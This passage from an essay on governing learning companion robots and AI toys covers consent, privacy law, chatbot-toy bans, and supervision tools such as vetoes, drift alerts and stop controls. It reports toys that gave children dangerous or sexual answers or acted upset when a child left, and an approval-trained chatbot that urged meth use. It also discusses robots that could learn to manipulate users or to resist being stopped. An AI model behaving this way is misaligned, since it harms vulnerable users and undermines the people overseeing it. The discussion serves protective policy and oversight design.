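A Facebook experiment showed how much this definition matters. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which friends' posts it showed to 689,003 users, leaving out some positive posts for one group and some negative posts for another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published the results in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points.

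These effects are tiny, but they are averages, so they tell us little about the most vulnerable users. An average fall of 0.1 points could mean that everyone changed by that amount, or that 2 per cent of users fell by 5 points and nobody else changed. We cannot tell which from the published averages.

The published paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided its board did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. After a public outcry, the journal's editors published a statement of concern. They accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that it had not fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

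The legal scholar James Grimmelmann objected that such an arrangement lets universities avoid review by leaving the experiment to a company. Michelle Meyer and several fellow ethicists defended Facebook, arguing that it was already choosing which posts people saw, without knowing how this affected them, and that condemning the study would encourage companies to keep such experiments secret. Meyer has also criticised what she calls the "A/B illusion", in which people accept either of two untested practices but object to an experiment that compares them.

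Her argument applies to robots too. If a company doesn't know whether its robot should comfort a crying child or fetch a parent, a careful comparison may be better than guessing. But Facebook's experiment lasted a week, and the company then reported the results. A learning robot may go on experimenting with the same person for years, and can act on its findings without anyone recording them.

### Forms and relationships

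Some researchers doubt that ethics boards protect people well even where they have authority. In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw on their studies of Paro and the wheeled companion robot Lovot in Canadian care homes. They argue that boards concentrate on signatures, capacity and protection from harm, and usually treat consent as a single event. They want researchers to pay more attention to residents' relationships and daily lives.

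Hung and colleagues describe Mr Lee, a resident with advanced dementia who could not sign a form and had no relative to sign for him. The usual rules would exclude him, although he was already isolated and might have enjoyed the robot. They suggest relying on staff who know a resident well. In their example, a care aide noticed that a resident smiled and leaned forward when others used the robot, and supported including him. The researchers and staff then watched him for signs of discomfort.

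This is a humane way to introduce someone to a robot, but it gives one employee a lot of influence, and a person who smiles at a robot hasn't necessarily agreed to train it. Other rules already provide for more independent safeguards. The Mental Capacity Act lets researchers nominate someone unconnected with the project to advise when a person has no one close to them. For children in state care, Subpart D requires an independent advocate in the riskier studies that offer them no direct benefit.

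Boards can also miss unfairness that doesn't appear in the documents they review. In one home, staff invited only English speakers to sessions with Paro. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old who spoke Mandarin, sat nearby and smiled as she watched. When a researcher invited her to join, she hugged the robotic seal and told it about her white cat. A board that had approved every document would have had no reason to notice that staff had left her out.

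Robots can also affect relationships between children. *Ethical Considerations in Designing and Testing Robots for Children in Educational Settings* (Arriaga, Neto and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which robots left a child out of a ball game while other children watched. The children who watched felt a weaker sense of belonging and control, but still wanted to play with those robots. They also behaved more kindly in a later task. Arriaga and colleagues conclude that adults need to supervise such encounters because the effects may carry over to other children. An ethics review form that covers only the risks to each participant could easily leave out these effects.

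### Should boards review products too?

One argument for extending ethics review to companies is that users face the same risks whether a university or a company runs the robot. Sedenberg and colleagues want companies to build research ethics into therapeutic robots from the start, with particular care for children, disabled people and older people. They argue that companies would benefit too, because university researchers may be unable to use data that a company collected without proper consent. Some companies already have their own ethics reviews, but no common standard governs them.

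The cost to small companies is a serious objection to mandatory review. If a thorough review cost $50,000, that would be $12.50 for each of the 4,000 Paro robots in use, but $1,000 per robot for a start-up with 50. The requirement could leave the market to large companies, which also collect the most data.

Delay can also cause harm. If a robot has learned behavior that frightens someone, its maker needs to correct it at once, without waiting for a committee. The Common Rule already allows researchers to remove immediate hazards without prior approval, and a rule for products could do the same. Reviewing the learning method and its limits, instead of every update, would avoid most other delays.

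Review would also be easier to justify if it covered only some products. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat hardly needs an ethics board. The case for review is strongest for robots that learn from the emotional reactions of children or people who cannot consent, especially if the company pools data on those reactions. A board paid by the company might be reluctant to refuse approval, so it would need members independent of the company and a duty to publish its decisions. Willowbrook's researchers had approval from several official bodies, and more committees of the same kind would not have helped the children.

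## The law on learning toys and companion robots sold to the public

A company that sells a learning robot to families seldom needs approval from an ethics board, but it must obey privacy and consumer law. Some laws let a company collect and use a child's data if a parent consents. Others prohibit a product or feature even if the parent consents. Both kinds of law mostly regulate what accompanies learning, such as recording and conversation, and hardly any rules mention learning from feedback.

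### Asking parents: the US children's privacy rule

The main US law on permission is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it through a rule that it amended in 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) covers online services that are directed to children under 13 or that knowingly collect personal information from them. Internet-connected toys can count as online services.

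The company must notify a parent and get the parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses the child's information. The parent can review what the company holds, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company may not make a child hand over more information than an activity reasonably requires.

The amendments to the COPPA Rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Parents can now let a company use their child's data without letting it share the data with others, unless the sharing is integral to the service. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) quotes the FTC's view that disclosing children's data to third parties to train AI is not integral. A toy company therefore needs separate consent before it gives a child's recordings to another company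 for AI training.

This rule treats sharing children's data separately from using it, but counts both personalisation and pooled training as use. A toy company that trains its own model on thousands of children's reactions has not disclosed them to anyone. It still needs parental consent for the training, but it can ask for consent to all its uses of the data at once.

| What happens to the child's reactions | Does COPPA require a parent's consent? |
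|---|---|
| The toy learns from them and sends nothing over the internet | Probably not |
| The company collects them to personalise her own toy | Yes |
| The company also uses them to train a model for all its toys | Yes, but one request can cover both uses |
| The company gives them to another company to train AI | Yes, separately |

The first row matters because COPPA covers only personal information collected online. It would not cover a toy that scores a child's smile, adjusts its policy and deletes the picture, all without an internet connection. The amendments added biometric identifiers to the rule, but only those that can help to recognise an individual. A score for how pleased someone looks cannot do that, though it probably becomes personal information if the company stores it with the child's account.

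A toy that learns offline helps protect a child's privacy, but it could still learn to look sad whenever the child wants to stop playing. COPPA controls who gets the child's information but does little about how the toy learns to behave toward the child.

For classroom robots, schools may give permission instead of parents. The FTC proposed rules on when schools could do this, but postponed them to avoid a conflict with planned changes to education privacy law. Its existing guidance lets schools consent if the company uses the data only for education. That could cover a robot that learns how to teach one class, but it would probably not cover using the data to train a product for sale elsewhere.

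### Alexa recordings and robot toys

In 2023 the FTC and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely. When parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it did not always delete the written transcripts. The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them.

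Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete inactive child accounts. The settlement also barred it from creating or improving products with data that parents had asked it to delete. The case established that a company cannot keep children's data forever just because it might be useful for training, but left open whether training on children's voices is wrong if parents have agreed and the company deletes the recordings on time.

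Parents may not know where a robot toy sends their children's data, as the 2025 case against Apitor illustrates. The Chinese company sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, who program and control them through a free app. The FTC alleged that Android users had to turn on location sharing to use the app, and that another company's software in the app sent children's precise locations to a third party in China, which could use them for any purpose, including advertising. According to the FTC, Apitor neither told parents nor asked for their consent, although it said in its privacy policies that it complied with COPPA.

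The proposed settlement included a $500,000 penalty, but suspended it because Apitor could not pay. The company also had to delete the data unless it notified parents and got their consent, which in effect let parents approve the collection after it had happened.

In both cases, the regulator stepped in only after the company had collected the data. Families cannot see where a toy sends a child's location. Parents also cannot sue under COPPA, so its protection depends on whether the FTC or a state notices the problem.

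### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of every age. When a company relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child under 16, a parent must normally agree, though countries can lower the age to 13. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. A company may instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its toys, but it must then give particular weight to the child's interests.

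When a company asks for consent, the GDPR protects choice better than COPPA. Under the GDPR, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree to different uses separately where that would be appropriate. A form with one box for recording a child, personalising her robot and training a model for other people's use would probably fail this test, even if a single company did all three.

The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific ground, such as providing care, to use it. A dementia diagnosis is health data, and so, probably, is a robot's running estimate of its user's confusion. Facial data gets extra protection as biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone, so a robot that measures smiles without identifying anyone may fall outside the stricter rules.

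Like COPPA, these rules concern data about people. A robot could comply with every one of them and still learn to distress its user.

### What testers heard from talking toys

Lawmakers in New York and California decided that parental permission was not enough for toys with built-in chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, describes an earlier talking toy, Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015. The doll sent a child's speech to a server, which chose a reply from thousands of scripted lines. It could mention something the child had told it weeks earlier. Mattel withdrew the doll after privacy concerns.

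Newer toys use language models, so nobody has written their replies in advance. In 2025 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four of them. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was the least reliable. It told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It also explained how to strike a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. When a tester brought up kink, the bear described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

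The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a tester who told Miko, a small robot, about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. The release also reports that two US senators found a public website where anyone could download thousands of pieces of data about Miko's conversations with particular children.

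PIRG published further tests in November 2026, shortly before New York's governor signed the ban. According to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026), some toys acted upset when a child had to leave, and safety limits weakened as conversations went on. Some could record children's voices or scan their faces. Parental controls were few or missing.

These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often children hear it, because the testers chose the topics. A four-year-old is far more likely to mention jumping off a bed than kink. The tests also reveal little about whether the toys learn from children. A language model's replies can change as a conversation gets longer even though nobody is training it. A toy that acts upset when a child leaves may have learned this from children's reactions, followed a script or imitated text it was trained on, and the child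 feels the same pressure to stay in each case.

The California analysis cites research on learning from feedback. It quotes a chatbot from experiments by Williams and colleagues that encouraged Pedro, a fictional taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, to take some to get through the week. The chatbot had become harmful because the researchers trained it to win simulated users' approval, but the analysis presents the example as a danger of chatbots that know a user's habits. The difference matters for the law because a ban on chatbots in toys still allows other toys to learn from approval.

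Legislators also considered the cases of teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These cases support concern about emotional dependence on chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about talking toys for young children because they involved teenagers using phones and computers.

### The bans in New York and California

California acted first, with the ban passing 39 to 0 in an early Senate vote and 74 to 1 in the Assembly before becoming law on 10 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) gives an end date but no start date, so under the state's usual rule for new laws, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

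New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar ban on 24 November 2026. The ban takes effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026). The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) gives that date as 22 February 2027. That was too late for the 2026 Christmas shopping season, so Hochul warned parents to choose toys carefully.

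| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |
| Age group the toy is for | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| Who can sue | Anyone the violation has injured | The attorney general, without proof of injury |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day per violation |

Under New York's law, a single violation that continued for a year could cost nearly $5.5 million. The ban applies to anyone who makes or sells a chatbot toy, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A shop could argue that it isn't an operator because it only sells the toy.

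Neither law takes away toys that families already own or requires companies to stop those toys from learning. A child who gets a talking robot for Christmas in 2026 can keep it, and her parents will still have to rely on privacy law and the company's settings.

The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and favours studying children's safety instead. New York's sponsors originally wanted both a moratorium and a study. The first version of their bill, shown in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026), included a study by several state agencies, but later versions dropped the study. The Senate sponsor's press release still described it in June 2026, although the enacted text does not require one.

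The law does not assign anyone to study the toys or write better rules during the temporary ban. This weakens the case for the ban, because its supporters say it will give experts time to do that work. The law also has no exemption for research, so a New York university that built a talking toy for an experiment might have to show that its prototype was not a consumer product. Legislators could reach 2032 with little more evidence than they had in 2026.

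If lawmakers wait for evidence before banning the toys, companies will discover the problems through the children who use them in the meantime. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the ban for this reason, arguing that children "should not be the testing ground" for such products. Families also lose little if a child has to wait a few years for a talking toy.

Critics worry more about how much the bans cover. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that an overly broad ban would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. An autistic child who practises conversation with a robot could be affected, though neither law covers a therapy device unless it is also a toy. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too vague. The state's retailers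 wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the final text has no such condition.

### Toys that learn without a chatbot

New York's ban depends on the definition of an AI companion. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines the term as a system that uses AI or "emotional recognition algorithms" to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The system must also remember earlier interactions to personalise later ones, ask about feelings without being prompted, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. A robot that learns from smiles would therefore be covered only if it also met these requirements.

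California's ban applies to a system that responds to users in natural language, can meet their social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A system can meet this definition without asking unprompted questions about feelings. The table applies both definitions to some imaginary toys for six-year-olds. Courts have not yet interpreted either ban.

| Toy | New York | California |
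|---|---|---|
| A bear that remembers the child, asks how she feels and chats about her life | Banned | Banned |
| A bear that remembers her and chats, but never raises the subject of feelings | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| A bear that chats but forgets everything when she switches it off | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A furry robot with recorded phrases that learns which ones make her smile | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
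| A silent robot seal that learns from stroking | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two toys most clearly learn from feedback. Tega, the furry robot that preschoolers trained with their facial expressions, would probably fall outside both bans if a company sold it as a toy. The first bear might not learn from feedback at all, since it could run on a fixed language model and keep a list of facts about the child, but both states would still ban it.

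A toy bear that can say anything is more dangerous than a robot pet that only whimpers, but a company could remove conversation from a toy and still let it learn. The robot pet could learn that a child stays longer if it whimpers when she stands up, which would put pressure on her without any words.

Hughes reports that in October 2026 New York's Governor Hochul signed a law against chatbot features that foster emotional dependency in children, encourage self-harm or involve them in sexually explicit conversations. Citizen Portal reports that during a floor debate on such a bill, legislators discussed a ban on "sycophancy", defined as repeated, uncritical reinforcement. They also discussed limiting how long a system could keep deeply personal information, to 12 hours in some circumstances.

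A rule against fostering dependency comes closer to addressing the problem of gameable feedback, because it applies no matter how the system acquired the behaviour. But New York wrote this law for chatbots, so it would probably not cover the whimpering pet either.

### Exploitation and emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI in any product, including robots that do not talk. Two of its bans are especially relevant to learning robots, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not these bans.

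One ban covers AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system substantially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended the distortion, as long as the system has that effect. This matters for a learning robot because its developers may not know what it has learned to do.

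The threshold of significant harm is high, however. If the imagined ice-lolly robot put a woman with dementia in hospital because she could no longer judge the risk, the ban might well apply. A robot that looks sad so that she stays another half hour exploits the same weakness, but significant harm from one evening would be hard to show. The harm might build up over hundreds of evenings, as she gradually stopped phoning her friends.

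The other ban covers AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A commercial version of Tega that scored pupils' pleasure would probably be illegal in a European school, even if every parent agreed. The ban would not affect a robot that learned from a "right" or "wrong" button, because that robot would not need to infer emotions. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university might still be able to study a robot that schools could not buy.

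The ban depends on where the robot is used, so it would not stop a child from training the same robot with her smiles at home. A therapist might use it with an autistic child under the medical exception, but a company could not rely on that exception simply by advertising its toy as good for well-being.

In a care home, the ban could stop a robot from reading a nurse's face to learn whether she approved of its behaviour, since it would be inferring a worker's emotions at work. But the robot could still read a resident's face all day, because the ban doesn't cover people who are neither workers nor pupils. Other parts of the Act treat emotion recognition as high-risk and require people to be told about it.

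The EU has also adopted a new toy safety regulation, which will apply from 1 August 2030. Manufacturers will have to assess a toy's safety before selling it and, where relevant, consider the risks that digital features pose to children's mental health. This could cover a robot pet that manipulates a child without speaking. At the time of the assessment, the toy will not yet have learned anything from the child who will own it, so the manufacturer would have to assess what it could learn as well as how it behaves when sold.

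### Less protection for older people

Companion robots for older people can have the features that worried lawmakers in toys. In 2022 New York's Office for the Aging began distributing ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion that starts conversations and remembers what its user has said. New York's new law would probably ban a teddy bear for six-year-olds that used similar technology.

New York has some rules for AI companions that apply whatever the user's age. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes a law that took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires safeguards and notices. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), the operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least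 every three hours.

These reminders suit an adult who might mistake a chatbot for a person. They help less if a woman with dementia forgets the message after ten minutes, and they don't include notice that the system learns from her. She may also know that a robot is not human but believe it will be lonely without her.

California requires a notice that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. A reasonable person would not mistake a plastic robot for a human, so its maker may not have to warn a user who does because of dementia. The state's extra safeguards, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only to users the operator knows are minors.

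| Protection | A child of six | A woman of 80 with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| US rule that someone else must approve data collection | COPPA requires a parent's consent | No equivalent |
| State ban on selling companions with chatbots | New York and California, for toys | No equivalent |
| New York's reminders that an AI companion is not human | Yes | Yes |
| New York's ban on features that foster dependency | Yes | No |
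| EU ban on exploiting age or disability | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on inferring emotions where she spends her day | Yes, at school | No, in a care home |

General law gives some protection to people with dementia who use companion robots. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whoever the victim is, and a robot sold as a medical device must meet medical safety rules. But selling a companion robot to people with dementia does not by itself require anyone to review the robot's learning.

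Some of this difference is justified, because most 80-year-olds can buy a robot and weigh up its risks, while a six-year-old cannot. A ban on selling companion robots to older people would treat age as incapacity and take away something many of them enjoy. Requiring a relative's consent would be just as insulting to those who manage their own affairs. Limiting the rule to people with dementia would not solve this, because companies often do not know who has it, and asking every customer for a diagnosis would create a privacy problem.

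Rules about features would avoid much of this difficulty. If the law prohibited companion robots from acting hurt when someone left the room, a company could comply without knowing anyone's age or diagnosis. The rule would protect a child, a lonely student and a woman with dementia, and nobody would have to give up the robot. It would apply whether a designer had programmed the behaviour or the robot had learned it.

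Such a rule could still go too far. A woman who lives alone may like a robot that tells her it missed her, and may not want lawmakers to ban the phrase for her own good. People with dementia can help decide where the limits should be. Dosso and colleagues consulted the dementia community on policy in 2025, and lawmakers could do the same before they write rules for robots in that community's homes.

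## Supervising a robot after it has begun to learn

Ethics boards and product laws mostly check a robot before it has learned anything from its user. Once it is in the user's home, someone has to notice what it is learning and be able to undo it. Developers can limit the learning in advance, and an adult can approve the robot's actions as it learns. Later safeguards include logs, alerts when behaviour changes, a way to restore an earlier policy and a stop control. Researchers have tried approval by an adult with real users, but the argument for the other safeguards is based mainly on how learning algorithms work.

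### Limits on what the robot can learn

A limit is most reliable when a fixed program outside the policy enforces it. Before every action, the program checks the robot's choice against a list and blocks anything that isn't allowed, however highly the policy scores it. A robot that may fetch three ice lollies a day will not fetch a fourth, even if the user smiled at each one.

The limits also have to cover when and how often the robot may act, because a robot that plays a song whenever a woman gets up may keep her in her chair. But limits on timing can rule out good behaviour too, since a familiar song might calm a woman who stands up in a panic.

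Developers can also change the reward. A robot that gets a point for each smile gets more points the longer its user stays, so it has an incentive to delay her. If the reward is instead the average number of smiles per minute, a longer visit brings no extra reward, but the robot could still learn bad ways to make her smile.

### An adult with a veto

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested a veto in two primary schools in Plymouth. Seventy-five children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about food chains with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The children moved ten animals around to feed them and keep them alive. The robot could choose from 655 actions, such as moving a mouse closer to some wheat as a hint, encouraging the child or repeating the rules.

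At first the robot gave no help on its own. A psychology doctoral student sat out of the children's view and chose its actions on a tablet. The robot stored each choice with the relevant facts about the game and suggested the same action when a similar situation arose. She could confirm the suggestion, cancel it or choose another action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its suggestion after a short delay.

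She trained the robot this way while it played with 25 children. Another 25 played with a robot that used the resulting policy without her, and the remaining 25 had a robot that only gave instructions. The robot that worked alone used only actions she had demonstrated, and at similar points in the game. However, it used four of the five common kinds of action either more often or less often than she had, so a robot that sticks to approved actions can still use them too often.

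Children with either helpful robot found more correct pairs of animal and food than children whose robot only gave instructions. But all three groups improved about equally on the tests, gaining 11 to 14 per cent of the knowledge they had lacked. The study did not compare the learned policy with a random or hand-written one.

The researchers also switched off the learning before the robot worked alone. The experiment therefore supports training a robot under supervision and then freezing its policy. It doesn't show that an adult can safely oversee a robot that keeps learning for years.

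This robot learned from the adult's choices instead of the children's approval, so it had no reason to try to make the children smile. A robot trained this way could still learn to serve the supervisor's own interests, such as a tired carer's wish for quiet.

### What the veto costs

The number of suggestions the teacher accepted, the number she rejected and the number of actions she chose herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. Senft and colleagues had expected her to have less to do as the robot improved. In the first minute with the 23rd child, she confirmed two of the robot's eight suggestions, replaced two and told it to wait after the other four, usually deciding within three seconds.

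She nevertheless felt that the work had become easier. According to her diary, she paid little attention to the suggestions in the first three sessions and let many through from about the twelfth. After many sessions, she reported that she still tended to block suggestions "even when they are valid". The researchers think the robot made suggestions too often for her to judge each one properly. The study had only one teacher, so it can't show whether others would have found the work easier.

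*LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) proposes a general method in which an expert helps to design a robot and then teaches it on the job. It draws on the Plymouth study and on another in a university gym, where the humanoid robot Pepper coached ten people through a beginners' running programme. A fitness instructor and the researchers spent about 12.5 hours designing the robot's role, actions and controls. The instructor then taught it during 151 of the 232 exercise sessions. In another 32 he let it carry out all its suggestions, and in the other 49 it followed fixed rules based on his expertise. The robot behaved better after he had taught it than when it followed the fixed rules.

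In both studies, the experts were still rejecting many suggestions when training ended, yet they judged the robot's behaviour favourably once it ran without their veto. Perhaps they had been rejecting good suggestions. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that a robot is unsafe, and a falling rate may only mean that the supervisor is tired.

The instructor could supervise the robot as part of his job, but family carers have little time to spare, even for robots that need no teaching. At eight suggestions a minute, a carer would face 480 decisions an hour. A companion robot would make far fewer suggestions, but letting it act unless someone objects is dangerous when nobody is watching.

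Suppose a robot suggests 200 actions a day, of which four would upset its user. A carer who watches a quarter of the time, and catches nine in ten bad suggestions while watching, will stop about one of the four. If every action needs the carer's approval, the robot can't upset the user while the carer is away, but it also can't carry out about 147 harmless actions. It might be better to let the robot carry out a short list of harmless actions freely and require approval for riskier ones.

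Winkle and colleagues point out that an older person at home could teach her own care robot, because she knows her needs best. They also suggest that an expert could guide a robot closely at first, then only veto its actions, and later supervise less. That schedule suits a robot that copies an expert. But a robot that learns from its user's approval may take months to discover how to influence her, and the expert may have stopped watching by then.

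### Logs and alerts

A carer who can't watch everything a robot does can read a log of its actions. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* describes a robot designed to measure a child's progress and report it to parents in an app. To supervise a learning robot, parents would also need to know how the robot itself had changed. A useful log entry might read: "Played music 14 times this week, up from 5, mostly when she was about to leave the room."

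Impressions are a poor substitute for such counts. The Plymouth teacher thought her workload had fallen when it hadn't, and a daughter who sees a robot every day may be slow to notice a gradual change. A log of the robot's actions is less intrusive than video, but it may still show when someone gets up at night.

Software can also raise an alert when a robot's behaviour drifts. One simple way to measure drift is to add up the sizes of the changes in how often the robot does each thing, then halve the total. Suppose its actions in January were 40 per cent songs, 30 per cent talk and 30 per cent silence, and in March they are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The changes add up to 40 percentage points, so the drift is 20 points. The family might ask for an alert at 15 points.

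The software should compare the robot with a policy that someone has approved, because comparing it with the previous week would miss slow changes. A robot that drifted two points a week in the same direction would never trigger a weekly alert set at 15 points, but after 20 weeks it would have drifted 40 points.

An alert should also check each situation separately. Suppose a robot looks sad in 5 per cent of its turns, spread over the day, and its user stands up to leave in 5 per cent of turns. If the robot learns to look sad every time she stands up and at no other time, it still looks sad in 5 per cent of turns, and an alert based on the overall figure would miss the change. Even a well-designed alert only shows that something has changed, and someone who knows the user has to judge whether the change is good for her.

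### Going back and stopping

Old policies are easy to keep if they are small. Tega's developers could have saved a copy of the preschool robot's table of scores every night. The Plymouth robot stored its examples separately, so someone could in principle delete those from one bad week.

However, restoring an old policy doesn't remove the cause of a bad habit. If the ice-lolly robot goes back to January's policy but keeps the same reward, it will learn to bring too many lollies again, so someone has to change the reward or add a limit as well. The user may also have changed, and January's policy may rely on conversations she can no longer follow.

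She also needs a way to stop the robot herself, such as a large button or a phrase like "go away". This control should halt the robot's movement and speech directly, so that it works whatever the policy has learned.

The robot must not learn to prevent a person from using its stop control. If it earns one point a minute and she stops it after 10 minutes of a 30-minute session, it misses 20 points, so it could earn more by delaying her. Developers can reduce this incentive by training the robot as if the session had continued normally. If she can't use any control, carers have to keep checking for dissent, as process consent requires.

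### Taking feedback back

Switching off the learning doesn't remove what the robot has already learned. Removing personalisation is simple, because deleting the policy, the stored feedback and all the backups returns the robot to its factory settings.

In pooled training, the company has mixed her reactions with other people's. It can't simply subtract hers if the shared model is a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI. It could if the model were only an average. With 1,000 people and an average rating of 0.60, removing someone who gave a rating of 1 would leave 599 ÷ 999, or about 0.5996. But training adjusts a neural network's many internal numbers step by step, and each step builds on the last, so her smile in March also affects what the model learns from everyone else in April.

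The thorough remedy is to train the model again without her data. To do this, the company must have kept everyone else's data and know which data is hers. Repeating the training for every withdrawal is expensive, but the company can cut the cost by dividing users into groups, training a model on each group and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal groups, one withdrawal affects one-twentieth of the training. But if 20 people chosen at random withdraw, they will come from about 13 groups on average, so the company will have to repeat most of the work. Grouping also means that each model learns from fewer people.

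Machine unlearning covers methods for removing the influence of particular data, usually without full retraining. For large models, most of these methods are approximate, adjusting the finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. As of 2026, they can often stop a model from reproducing particular material with a fraction of the computation that retraining needs, but developers can't reliably use them to prove that the influence is gone. Further training can bring back material that seemed to have been removed. One child's effect on a robot's behaviour is even harder to check, because there may be no sentence or picture to look for.

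In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) similarly argues that deleting children's chatbot conversations would not prove that a model had lost what it learned from them, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model.

Regulators have a harsher remedy, which is to order a company to destroy its models. Jones describes a 2022 order that made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built with personal information from children under 13. The FTC also made the company behind the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with users' biometric data. Both orders dealt with data that the companies had obtained improperly. Someone who consents and later changes their mind can hardly expect a company to destroy a model that thousands of other people's robots rely on.

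A company can promise a person that it will immediately stop using her reactions and leave them out of the next version of the model. It should tell her when that version is due and warn her that robots without an internet connection may keep the old one.

### When the company closes

A family can also lose control of a robot when its maker runs out of money. Moxie, the robot that reported children's progress to their parents, cost $799 and, according to Gizmodo, was marketed to children aged five to ten as a trusted companion. Its maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed.

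According to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*, Moxie could not work without the company's servers and would probably stop within days. Embodied offered no refunds, though it hoped to help recent buyers if it could sell the business. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children.

The company later found a partial solution. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered software, without technical support, that let families run the robot from home, but only if they had installed an update by 30 January 2025, before the servers closed. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* notes that many owners may have missed the update or struggled with the set-up, and calls for end-of-life standards. It also reports the collapse of Aldebaran, the company behind NAO and Pepper, the robots used in the Plymouth and gym studies.

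Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but a company that bought Embodied would receive the data and decide how to use it. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* explains that pictures of a child stayed on the robot, but data about facial expressions drawn from those pictures left it. A sale could therefore have given the buyer a record of a child's expressions without the pictures themselves.

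The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company, raised the same problem on a much larger scale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reported more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed agreement did not restrict how the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, could use or pass on the data. The bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it.

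Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.ai said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. Other users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. The sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

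This protects many children, but perhaps not everyone who used the service as a child. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. Some of those users will have turned 18 since, and the company's promise doesn't clearly cover messages they wrote as minors.

The sale also includes the company's AI models. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' interactions, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that it used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve them. The states had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, but the company did not mention such an exclusion in its announcement. The buyer could therefore receive models shaped by children's conversations without receiving the children's accounts. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer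 that it had records of where each model's training data came from, so the court could at least ask to see them.

A learning robot that keeps its policy and software on board would avoid much of this trouble, because it could keep working without the company. The family would still need someone to repair it and fix security faults.

### Should robots learn from these users at all?

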